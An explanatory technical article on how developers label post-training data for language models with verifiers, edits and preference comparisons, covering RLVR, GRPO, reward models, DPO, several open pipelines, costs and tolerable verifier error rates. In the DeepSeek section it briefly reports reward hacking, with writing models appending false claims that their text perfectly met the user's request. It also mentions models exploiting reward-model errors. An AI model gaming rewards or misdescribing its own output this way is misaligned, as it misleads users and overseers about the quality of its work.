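# Choosing between verifiers, edits and preference comparisons when labelling data for language models

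## Three ways to label a training prompt, and what each costs

During pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

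This further training is called post-training. Developers collect prompts, obtain responses to them, and adjust the model's parameters to make good responses more probable. A prompt alone doesn't show which responses are good, so each prompt needs a label. The label may come from a program that checks the answer, a person who corrects a response, or a person who picks the better of two responses. These labels differ in price and in what a model can learn from them, and a developer with a limited budget has to choose among them.

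### What each label records

A verifier is a program that checks a response against a known answer, a test suite or a formal constraint and returns a score, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A supervised edit is a model's response that a person has corrected, unlike a demonstration, which a person writes from scratch. The model then learns to imitate the corrected response. A preference comparison is a judgment that one response to a prompt is better than one or more others.

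Take three prompts: a multiplication problem, a question about why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, and a request for a short condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. Suppose the model's draft answer to the spoon question includes the false claim that the metal is at a lower temperature.

| Prompt | A verifier records | An edit records | A comparison records |
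|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | Pass if the final number is 408, otherwise fail | The working, with the faulty line put right | Which of two solutions is better, even if both end in a wrong number |
| Why does the metal spoon feel colder? | Little of use: a search for the word "conducts" would pass a wrong explanation that contained it | "Both spoons are at room temperature. Metal carries heat away from your hand faster." | Which of two explanations is better, even if both contain the temperature error |
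| Write a condolence note | The length, or the presence of the colleague's name | One person's wording, out of many that would serve | Which note a reader would rather receive |

The multiplication has one right answer, and a few lines of code can check whether the response contains it. The explanation has a specific fault that a knowledgeable person can fix in a sentence. The note has no right answer and may have no specific fault, but most readers can tell a warm note from a stiff one.

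Verifiers can check more than arithmetic. Lambert points out that unit tests can check code that has many correct forms, and that a simple function can confirm that a response followed an instruction such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Comparisons leave out the reason for the choice. Lambert's *Lecture 2* shows two one-sentence answers on why the sky is blue, one of which explains Rayleigh scattering while the other becomes vague. The label marks the scattering answer as better but doesn't record anything about accuracy or tone.

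### The objective each label feeds

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$.

A verifier's scores feed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces rollouts, which are complete responses sampled from the model in training, and the training program maximizes their average score:

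$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $v(x,y)$ is the verifier's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and rollouts. When every score is 0 or 1, this quantity is the model's pass rate.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) shows how the scores are used to update the model. Four attempts at one maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's mean (0.5) from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation (also 0.5). The right attempts get +1 and the wrong ones −1, so the update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all four attempts had scored the same, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned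 nothing. Lambert reports that, for this reason, many developers sample a batch of responses to each problem before training and keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

An edit feeds supervised finetuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a given target response by minimizing its negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

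The edited response $y$ has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from tokens the model gave a low probability, and in an edited response many of these will be the ones the person changed. The formula does not include the original draft, so SFT treats an edit exactly like a demonstration.

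A comparison supplies neither a score nor a text to imitate, so developers often convert it first. They train a reward model, which learns from comparisons to score single responses. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every item has a positive strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, gives

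$$P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

The chosen response is $y_c$, the rejected one is $y_r$, $\succ$ means "wins against", and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the reward model gives it a 0.88 probability of winning, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities or the loss, so a score shows how a response compares with others, not whether it is correct.

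Reinforcement learning can then maximize the reward model's score, usually with a penalty:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because a reward model is only a proxy for human judgment, and a model trained too hard against it exploits its errors. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty when the reward comes from a verifier, which Lambert attributes partly to the lower risk of such over-optimization.

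Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio between the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to response $y$. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response equals $\beta h_\theta(y)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

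$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c)-h_\theta(y_r)]\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities. Lambert describes a common side effect in which both probabilities fall, but the rejected response's falls further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Lambert also judges DPO slightly weaker than reinforcement learning on the same kind of data, though much simpler to run.

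### Where the money goes

Nearly all the cost of labelling with a verifier comes before its first use. Someone has to gather prompts with known answers, write the tests, and write code that finds the final answer in a page of working. After that, each verdict costs almost nothing. If a verifier cost $10,000 to build and then scored a million rollouts, the building cost would be one cent per verdict. The saving depends on how many rollouts the verifier scores, and a new kind of task may need a new verifier.

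Verma found that generating the rollouts was by far the slowest stage of training on a verifier's verdicts, because the model has to write out every attempt in full before the program can check it. Scoring usually took little compute. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning also needs a far larger investment in infrastructure than SFT or DPO. All of this is wasted if the verifier checks for the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

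An edit takes more work the further the draft is from acceptable, because the editor has to read it, find what is wrong and write the replacement. Correcting one false sentence in a good explanation takes little writing, although it may take an expert to notice the error. Editing a hopeless draft can take more work than writing a demonstration, since the editor reads the draft and then writes the whole response anyway.

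Comparing responses requires no writing, but the annotator has to read at least two. If each is 400 words, the annotator reads 800 words to make one choice, and an editor who reads one response and repairs a sentence may well finish sooner. Ranking more responses at once yields more comparisons per response read. Lambert shows in his lecture that a ranking of $K$ responses breaks up into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield six pairs.

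Lambert (2026) puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators took less than half as long to make holistic preference judgments as to score responses against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. That comparison didn't include edits, so it doesn't establish their price.

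Comparisons also go out of date. They work best when they are on-policy, which strictly means that the responses come from the current version of the model in training, though developers often apply the term to preference data from the same family of models. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, with more waste in the early ones, and warns that data a team cannot use promptly tends to go stale. Human-written SFT targets are much less time-sensitive, and a verifier is not time-sensitive at all, because it can score a later model's responses as readily as the current model's.

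### What a model can learn from each

A verifier can label unlimited fresh rollouts from the model itself. Training can therefore reinforce a method that no person ever demonstrated, provided the model finds it at least occasionally. In Verma's first run, the model could not yet attempt the task, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma later trained a search agent whose queries were all malformed. A short round of SFT on a few hundred good examples made some of its attempts pass, so reinforcement learning could begin. In Verma's small-scale measurements, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

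An edit can supply a target that the model might not produce in a thousand samples, such as the correct account of the spoons. But even a model that imitates a person perfectly will only match that person. Imitation can also miss the reasoning behind a text. Verma's team fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert search sessions, many of which included a second search after poor results. The model learned to write tidy queries, but it answered after one search regardless of the results.

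A comparison ranks only responses sampled from the model or another model. When both explanations of the spoons are wrong, the label still marks one as preferred, and training moves the model towards a better-written error. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct, though he adds that models can still learn from such pairs. Comparisons still have two advantages over edits. People find it far easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, and the rejected response gives the model an example of what to avoid, which SFT does not provide.

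### A cheaper annotator

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade or compare responses. It most often replaces the human in comparisons, but it can also score responses against rubrics. Lambert estimates that an AI judgment costs less than one cent, using GPT-4o, an older model by 2026, as his example. The cheapest human label costs at least a hundred times as much. The lower price opened preference training to groups such as open research teams, which could seldom afford the $100,000 to $1 million that human preference data cost in the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

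A judge's verdict is a model's opinion, so it is weaker evidence than a passed unit test. Judges are inconsistent, and they tend to favour long responses and responses they wrote themselves. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Spending more on labels will average out noise but not bias, so a thousand more verdicts from a judge that favours long answers will only teach the model to write longer ones. Lambert cites work that found that the best balance was to send a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a judge, and he reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

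### One prompt or the whole mix

Choosing a label involves two decisions. The first is whether, for a given prompt and perhaps a draft answer, a program should check the answer, a person should correct it, or a person should compare it with another. In a pipeline, a routing rule makes this decision by assigning each prompt, or part of one, to a labelling method. The second is how much of each kind of label to buy with a fixed sum, such as how many demonstrations and how many comparisons.

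Developers can set the overall mix of labels without deciding which prompt gets which label, or the reverse. By Lambert's account, the recipe for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, used roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples for SFT and comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Those totals, now historical, set the mix but leave open which label each prompt should get. If a rule instead sends every checkable prompt to a verifier, it decides each case, and the mix depends on how many checkable prompts the collection contains.

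## DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Tülu 3: sorting prompts by whether an answer can be checked

Several openly documented pipelines follow this rule or a similar one. Their developers use a program to check answers where one can, and a model to score the rest. They then discard many of the checkable prompts because they are too easy or too hard for the model in training to learn from.

### Rules, reference answers and learned rewards

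DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024 and has since replaced it with the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The older pipeline is still worth knowing because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states plainly that if a rule can validate the answer to a question, a rule supplies the reward. On maths problems with a definite result, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a program can find it. On problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases.

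A reward model handles everything else. If the question has a correct answer in free-form words, the reward model checks whether the response matches it. If there is no correct answer, as in creative writing, it scores the response without a reference. Under this rule, a program checks the answer to 17 × 24. For the question about the spoons, a reward model could compare the response with a reference such as "metal carries heat away from the hand faster". The condolence note has no reference, so its score has to come from learned preferences.

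DeepSeek's developers used rules wherever they could because, they argued, rules resist manipulation. They reported no experiment testing this choice, but a known fault of learned rewards supports it. In reward hacking, training finds responses that score well without being good. For example, *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes writing models that learned to append long explanations of how perfectly the text met the user's request, even when it didn't. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek built preference data that included both the reward and the reasoning behind it.

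Alibaba's Qwen team used nearly the same scheme for Qwen3, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The last stage of its reinforcement learning covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The team used rules to check instruction following and format. For queries with a reference answer, an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored the response against the reference. The team chose a model for this because a rigid rule can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "three quarters" for 0.75. For queries without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preference data scored the response.

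To build the dataset that prepared Qwen3 for reasoning, the team also used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove queries that were not easily verifiable, including those with several sub-questions and those that asked for general text. The team published no error rate for this step.

People had other jobs in both pipelines, though neither team describes them as editing. DeepSeek-V2.5 generated the SFT responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators verified them. The developers don't specify whether annotators corrected wrong responses or discarded them. At Qwen, annotators assessed responses by hand when QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, consistently failed a problem. This is a sensible use of human time, because repeated failures may mean that the problem is hard, that the reference answer is wrong or that the checker rejects valid answers, and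 a person can tell which.

### Where a 2026 pipeline draws the line

StepFun, a Chinese company, pairs every verifiable prompt with a verifier for its task, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on its open model. Programs check logic, instruction following and code. StepFun uses models to check answers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM), even though it had limited its scientific data to unambiguous questions with a single determinable solution.

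StepFun tested that choice on an internal model and found that, over 450 training steps, model-based verifiers for STEM beat math-verify, a program that parses and compares mathematical answers, by an average of 2.0 percent. The gain is modest and probably depends on the form of the answers. In training runs reported in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. The choice made less difference on a dataset full of numerical answers from maths competitions. The paper also compares math-verify with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 test cases, but these were chosen because math-verify disagreed with a judge built on OpenAI's o3, so the results don't measure how often a rule fails on ordinary problems.

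Whether a program can check an answer therefore depends more on the answer's form than on its subject. A few lines of code can check a physics answer such as "9.8", but if the answer is an equation with several equivalent forms, checking it may require a model. The developer then has to pay to run that model on every rollout.

For tasks without a verifiable answer, StepFun trained a reward model on pairs of responses. This model reasons in writing before comparing each new response with a fixed reference response. The training program converts the model's confidence that the new response is better into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which becomes the reward. Unlike the reference answer to a maths problem, this reference need not be correct, because it is used only for comparison. StepFun also gave zero reward to any response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language,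 even if it compared well with the reference.

A judge can prefer the right response for a spurious reason, so StepFun added another model that lowered the judge's training reward when this happened. In a test over 200 training steps, this improved results on every benchmark by 0.5 to 3 percent. Research reports written by StepFun's model fell between the verifiable and non-verifiable groups, and an LLM judge graded them with a rubric.

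### What Tülu 3 made checkable

Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, gives a sense of how many prompts such sorting yields and what they are worth. Its developers introduced the name RLVR. They assembled 29,946 prompts with verifiers:

- 7,473 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K training set. The program extracts the final number in the response and compares it with the known answer.
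- 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set. The program looks for the answer in several formats, because models often ignored the format in the instructions.
- 14,973 instructions with a checkable constraint. The developers sampled ordinary instructions and attached constraints from a published list, each with its own checking function.

The instructions with constraints make up exactly half of the collection, and the developers made them checkable themselves. A request for a short story has no correct answer, but if it also asks for at least 300 words, a program can check the length. The program checks nothing else, so a dull story of 300 words passes. The developers found cases in which training over-optimized for the constraint.

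The preference stage, which came before RLVR, was about nine times larger, with 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, four models wrote responses, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and the developers drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. More than 65,000 of the pairs came from prompts with added constraints. Tülu 3 therefore labelled instructions with constraints by both methods, using preference comparisons in this stage and verifiers in the next.

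RLVR added a little to this, mostly on the skills that the verifiers checked. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | 8B after preferences | 8B after RLVR | 70B after preferences | 70B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
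| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The preference stage had already raised the 8B model's average from about 60 to 64.4. The gains from RLVR on MATH and IFEval may be slightly overstated, because the developers chose the final 8B version partly by its scores on those tests. Some other runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. The 70B model did not improve on GSM8K, which its developers thought was probably because it was already close to the ceiling.

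RLVR also used more compute. Preference training of the 8B model took 10 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), while RLVR took 65 hours on eight. For arithmetic, though, the verifier was clearly the better source of reward. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's made the GSM8K results worse and the overall averages noisier.

### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

Even after prompts are sorted by task, a checkable prompt can still be useless to a particular model because of how the scores drive the update. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 both used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in Verma's example of four attempts at one maths question. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a critic, a second model that predicts how much reward to expect. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO replaces the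 critic's prediction with the average score of a group of rollouts.

For a prompt $x$, the model samples $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$, and the verifier gives them scores $v_1,\dots,v_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{v_i-\operatorname{mean}(v_1,\dots,v_G)}{\operatorname{std}(v_1,\dots,v_G)}$$

Training then maximizes, on average over prompts,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

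The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the probability the model now gives to rollout $i$ with the probability it gave when it sampled that rollout. Training raises the ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip function removes the incentive to move the ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ or below $1-\varepsilon$, so one batch can't change the model too much. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

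If one rollout in eight passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If seven pass, the lone failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight complete responses it generated.

The chance of avoiding this is easy to work out. Suppose that the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. All $G$ attempts pass with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Every other outcome is a mixed group, so

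$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and $p=0.5$, the probability that a group contains both passes and failures is $1-2/256$, or about 0.99. At $p=0.95$, all eight rollouts pass with probability 0.66, so only about 0.34 of the groups are mixed.

| Pass rate | Share of mixed groups, $G=8$ | Share of mixed groups, $G=16$ | Rollouts needed per mixed group, $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
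| 0.50 | 0.99 | more than 0.99 | 8 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 10 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 24 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 104 |

Larger groups help, but they require more rollouts. The formula uses the pass rate for a single prompt, and the average for a whole collection can be misleading. If the model always solves half the prompts in a collection and never solves the other half, the average is 0.5 but no group is mixed.

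This is mainly a problem for pass/fail verifiers, because a reward model that outputs a decimal score will rarely give eight responses the same score. With a reward model, though, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify differences that are only noise. Two responses with scores of 7.01 and 7.02 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one had failed and the other had passed.

### The limits that pipelines set on pass rate

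Developers therefore filter checkable prompts again, by how often the model solves them. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) says that practitioners routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves, and that recent work finds the training signal peaks at intermediate pass rates. It compares this to exam design, where a question that every candidate gets right can't separate strong candidates from weak ones. For a pass rate $p$, the average squared advantage without division by the standard deviation is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.5$ and is about five times as large there as at $p=0.95$.

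The loosest numerical limit comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. According to Jia and colleagues, DAPO drops a prompt if its rollouts all pass or all fail, then samples extra prompts to fill the batch. This filter always matches the model's current ability, but the model has to write the rollouts before the program can discard them. Lambert's band, a pass rate of 20 to 80 percent measured before training, is much stricter. Developers might accept the smaller collection because, as the table shows, 83 percent of groups of eight rollouts still contain both passes and failures at either edge of the band.

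Screening prompts before training can misjudge them, though. If a developer tries each prompt eight times, about two thirds of the prompts with a true pass rate of 0.05 will show no success. A filter that treats these as impossible will remove some of the hardest prompts the model could have learned from. Pass rates also rise during training, so a prompt inside the band at the start may be useless later.

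The Qwen team published its criteria for selecting prompts but attached no numbers to them. Prompts for the reasoning stage had to be new to the model, learnable for it, as challenging as possible, and spread over many sub-domains. The team had already removed queries that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could answer without step-by-step reasoning. This left 3,995 query-verifier pairs. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1, which shows that a verifier can be worth building for a few thousand prompts. Tülu 3 had more than seven times as many verifiable prompts and gained far less, but its models, algorithm and starting points were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that prompt selection made the difference.

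Developers can also change a task's difficulty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained a model to escape a room in a simple game. The games the model had originally learned from allowed 20 steps, which was enough for every attempt to succeed. No group of attempts would then have given a training signal, so the paper cut the limit to between four and seven steps.

A prompt the model never solves may need a different kind of label. A demonstration or an edit can lead to the first success, as good examples did for Verma's search agent, and training with the verifier can then reinforce it. When the model always gets the answer right, a developer who still wants a clearer or better-organized response has to label that quality in some other way, for instance with comparisons.

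### When a verifier pays for itself

Whether a checkable prompt should go to a verifier is also a question of price. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of building the verifier, $N$ the number of prompts it serves, and $h$ the cost of a human label for one prompt. The verifier is cheaper when

$$\frac{F}{N}<h,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad N>\frac{F}{h}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier costs $20,000 to build. It would break even at 20,000 prompts if each human label costs $1, at 4,000 if each costs $5, and at 2,000 if each costs $10. Under these assumptions, a collection the size of Qwen3's would almost exactly break even at $5 per label, and one the size of Tülu 3's would pay off even at $1.

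$N$ should include only the prompts that remain after the pass-rate filter. If half of the original prompts are too easy or too hard, the $5 case needs 8,000 prompts before filtering.

The formula also assumes that an extra prompt costs nothing once the verifier exists. This is nearly true of GSM8K, where the answers came with the dataset and one program reads them all. It is false for agents that operate software. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that work through a computer's graphical interface, explains why its developers stopped writing such tasks by hand. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a test of its own, and all of them have to agree. If every prompt adds a cost $c$, the break-even becomes

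$$N>\frac{F}{h-c}$$

and when $c$ is as large as $h$, no number of prompts will recover the fixed cost. StepFun built 50,000 verified coding environments from more than 15,000 software repositories, with an automated pipeline that succeeded on 40 percent of its attempts. At that rate, a usable environment takes two and a half attempts on average. If one attempt cost $2, again an invented figure, each environment would cost $5, and a $5 human label would be the better buy.

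Reuse can make a verifier the cheaper option again. In Tülu 3's experiments on GSM8K, the program scored about 100,000 rollouts on 7,473 prompts, or about 13 per prompt. At an illustrative $1 per verdict, people would have charged $100,000 for the same work. But most developers would instead buy one human comparison per prompt and train a reward model to score the rollouts, so cost per prompt is usually the fairer basis. Even then, the formula treats a verifier's score and a human comparison as equally useful. Tülu 3's results suggest they aren't, because the verifiers improved arithmetic but did little for most other skills.

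The choice should also account for the work of testing the verifier. UI-Mate requires every verifier to return 0 in the task's starting state and 1 in a reference state where the task is complete, but a careless test can meet both conditions. If the task is to save a report, a test that checks only for a file with the right name returns 0 before the agent starts and 1 when the report is there, but it also returns 1 for an empty file. UI-Mate therefore stress-tests and repairs each verifier in a separate stage before training begins.

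## How accurate an automatic verifier has to be

A verifier can accept a wrong response (a false positive), as when a test passes an empty file, or reject a right one (a false negative), as when a checker rejects "three quarters" because its reference answer is 0.75. Almost every verifier makes some errors, so a developer has to decide how many to tolerate before using another labelling method for a prompt.

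Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, suggest that a verifier can have quite a high error rate and still be good enough for training. They trained models on the verdicts of LLM judges, and one of the most successful judges disagreed with much more expensive models on about a fifth of its verdicts. Simple arithmetic explains how training can succeed with such a verifier, and when it can't.

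### Why random errors only weaken the signal

Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of right responses that a verifier accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Suppose that the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, and that the chance of an error doesn't depend on which right or wrong response the model gives. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

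The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The remaining term is the true success rate multiplied by $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has $J=0.8$. If training raises the true success rate from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.58. In a group where half the responses are correct, a perfect verifier would score the correct ones 0.5 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.5 below it. This verifier scores them 0.4 above and 0.4 below on average, so the expected update is a fifth weaker but points in the same direction. Averaging out the errors takes roughly $1/J^2$ times as many rollouts, or about 1.6 times here.

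At $J=0$ the verifier accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and the model learns nothing about correctness. Below zero, training favours wrong answers.

Random errors also produce updates when every rollout in a group is wrong and the model should learn nothing. With a false positive rate of 0.1, at least one rollout passes in 57 percent of groups of eight wrong rollouts, and if only one passes, it gets a large advantage. These updates cancel out over many groups if the errors really are random, but they still waste compute. A filter that drops only groups whose rollouts all get the same score will also let many impossible prompts through.

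### Errors injected on purpose

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on code, where unit tests gave them an almost error-free baseline. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and flipped the test results at a chosen rate $f$. Both kinds of error had rate $f$, so $J=1-2f$. In the main runs, each flip applied to all 16 rollouts for a prompt. They scored the models on 90 other problems using the true test results.

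| Flip rate | $J$ | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

The score was 0.487 before training. It rose even at a flip rate of 50 percent, partly because responses without a code block still received their usual penalty. The results at 20 percent look as good as those at 10 percent, but with four runs at that rate, the 95 percent confidence interval includes a loss of two points.

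Inverting a whole group is also a mild form of noise, because it either preserves the ranking of the responses or reverses it completely. Flipping the results of individual rollouts, which is closer to the formula's assumption, lowered the best score to 0.864 at an error rate of 10 percent. The formula therefore gives the direction of learning but doesn't predict the final loss.

The balance between false positives and false negatives also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a coding experiment with $J$ fixed at 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 with clean rewards.

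### Twelve judges with errors of their own

The cheap-verifier study injected no errors and tested no ladder of error rates. Its errors were the judges' own mistakes, which makes it more realistic but harder to interpret. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical tasks from HealthBench, and the 8B model also on legal and financial tasks from PRBench. Each task had a rubric. A judge decided whether the response met each criterion, and the HealthBench reward was

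$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,V(x,y,c_j)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $V$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $c_j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is negative for a criterion that describes a fault. PRBench used a similar formula, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by 0.1, while a mistake by a pass/fail verifier changes it by 1. Errors on separate criteria can also partly offset one another, so a judge that is accurate enough for a rubric may not be accurate enough to check a single answer.

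Nobody had the true verdicts for these tasks, so the researchers used three expensive models as references: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They screened 52 models for agreement with Opus and chose 12 as training judges. They trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt, and then had the three reference models grade the trained models.

The table shows some of the results on the hard HealthBench tasks. The values of $J$ are approximate and are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

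| Training judge | Agreement with references | $J$ | 8B model's score | 1.7B model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.55 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
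| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement with the reference verdicts identified the weakest judge but was a poor guide to the others. LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were little better than chance, slightly improved the 8B model but ruined the 1.7B model, whose average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 Next 80B disagreed with the references on 35 percent of verdicts, yet the 8B model trained with it did slightly better than the one trained with GPT oss 20B. Qwen3 8B agreed with the references reasonably often, but all three models trained with it finished below their starting scores, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

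Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Opus and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, mainly because Gemma's tokens are much cheaper. Across the three domains, the 8B models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Plesner and colleagues also considered choosing the cheapest judge that agrees with the reference on at least 80 percent of verdicts, or the cheapest of all if none does. Models trained with judges chosen this way scored an average of 2.7 points below those trained with the best judge, and 6.2 points below on the mixed set of hard and easier HealthBench tasks.

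These gaps probably make the cheap judges look better than they are. The researchers singled out Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the models trained with it performed, whereas a developer has to choose a judge before training. Because of the cost, they didn't train a model with any of the three references, so the study doesn't show how much a better judge would have added. All the trained models belonged to one family and had at most 8 billion parameters. There were no controlled repeats, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

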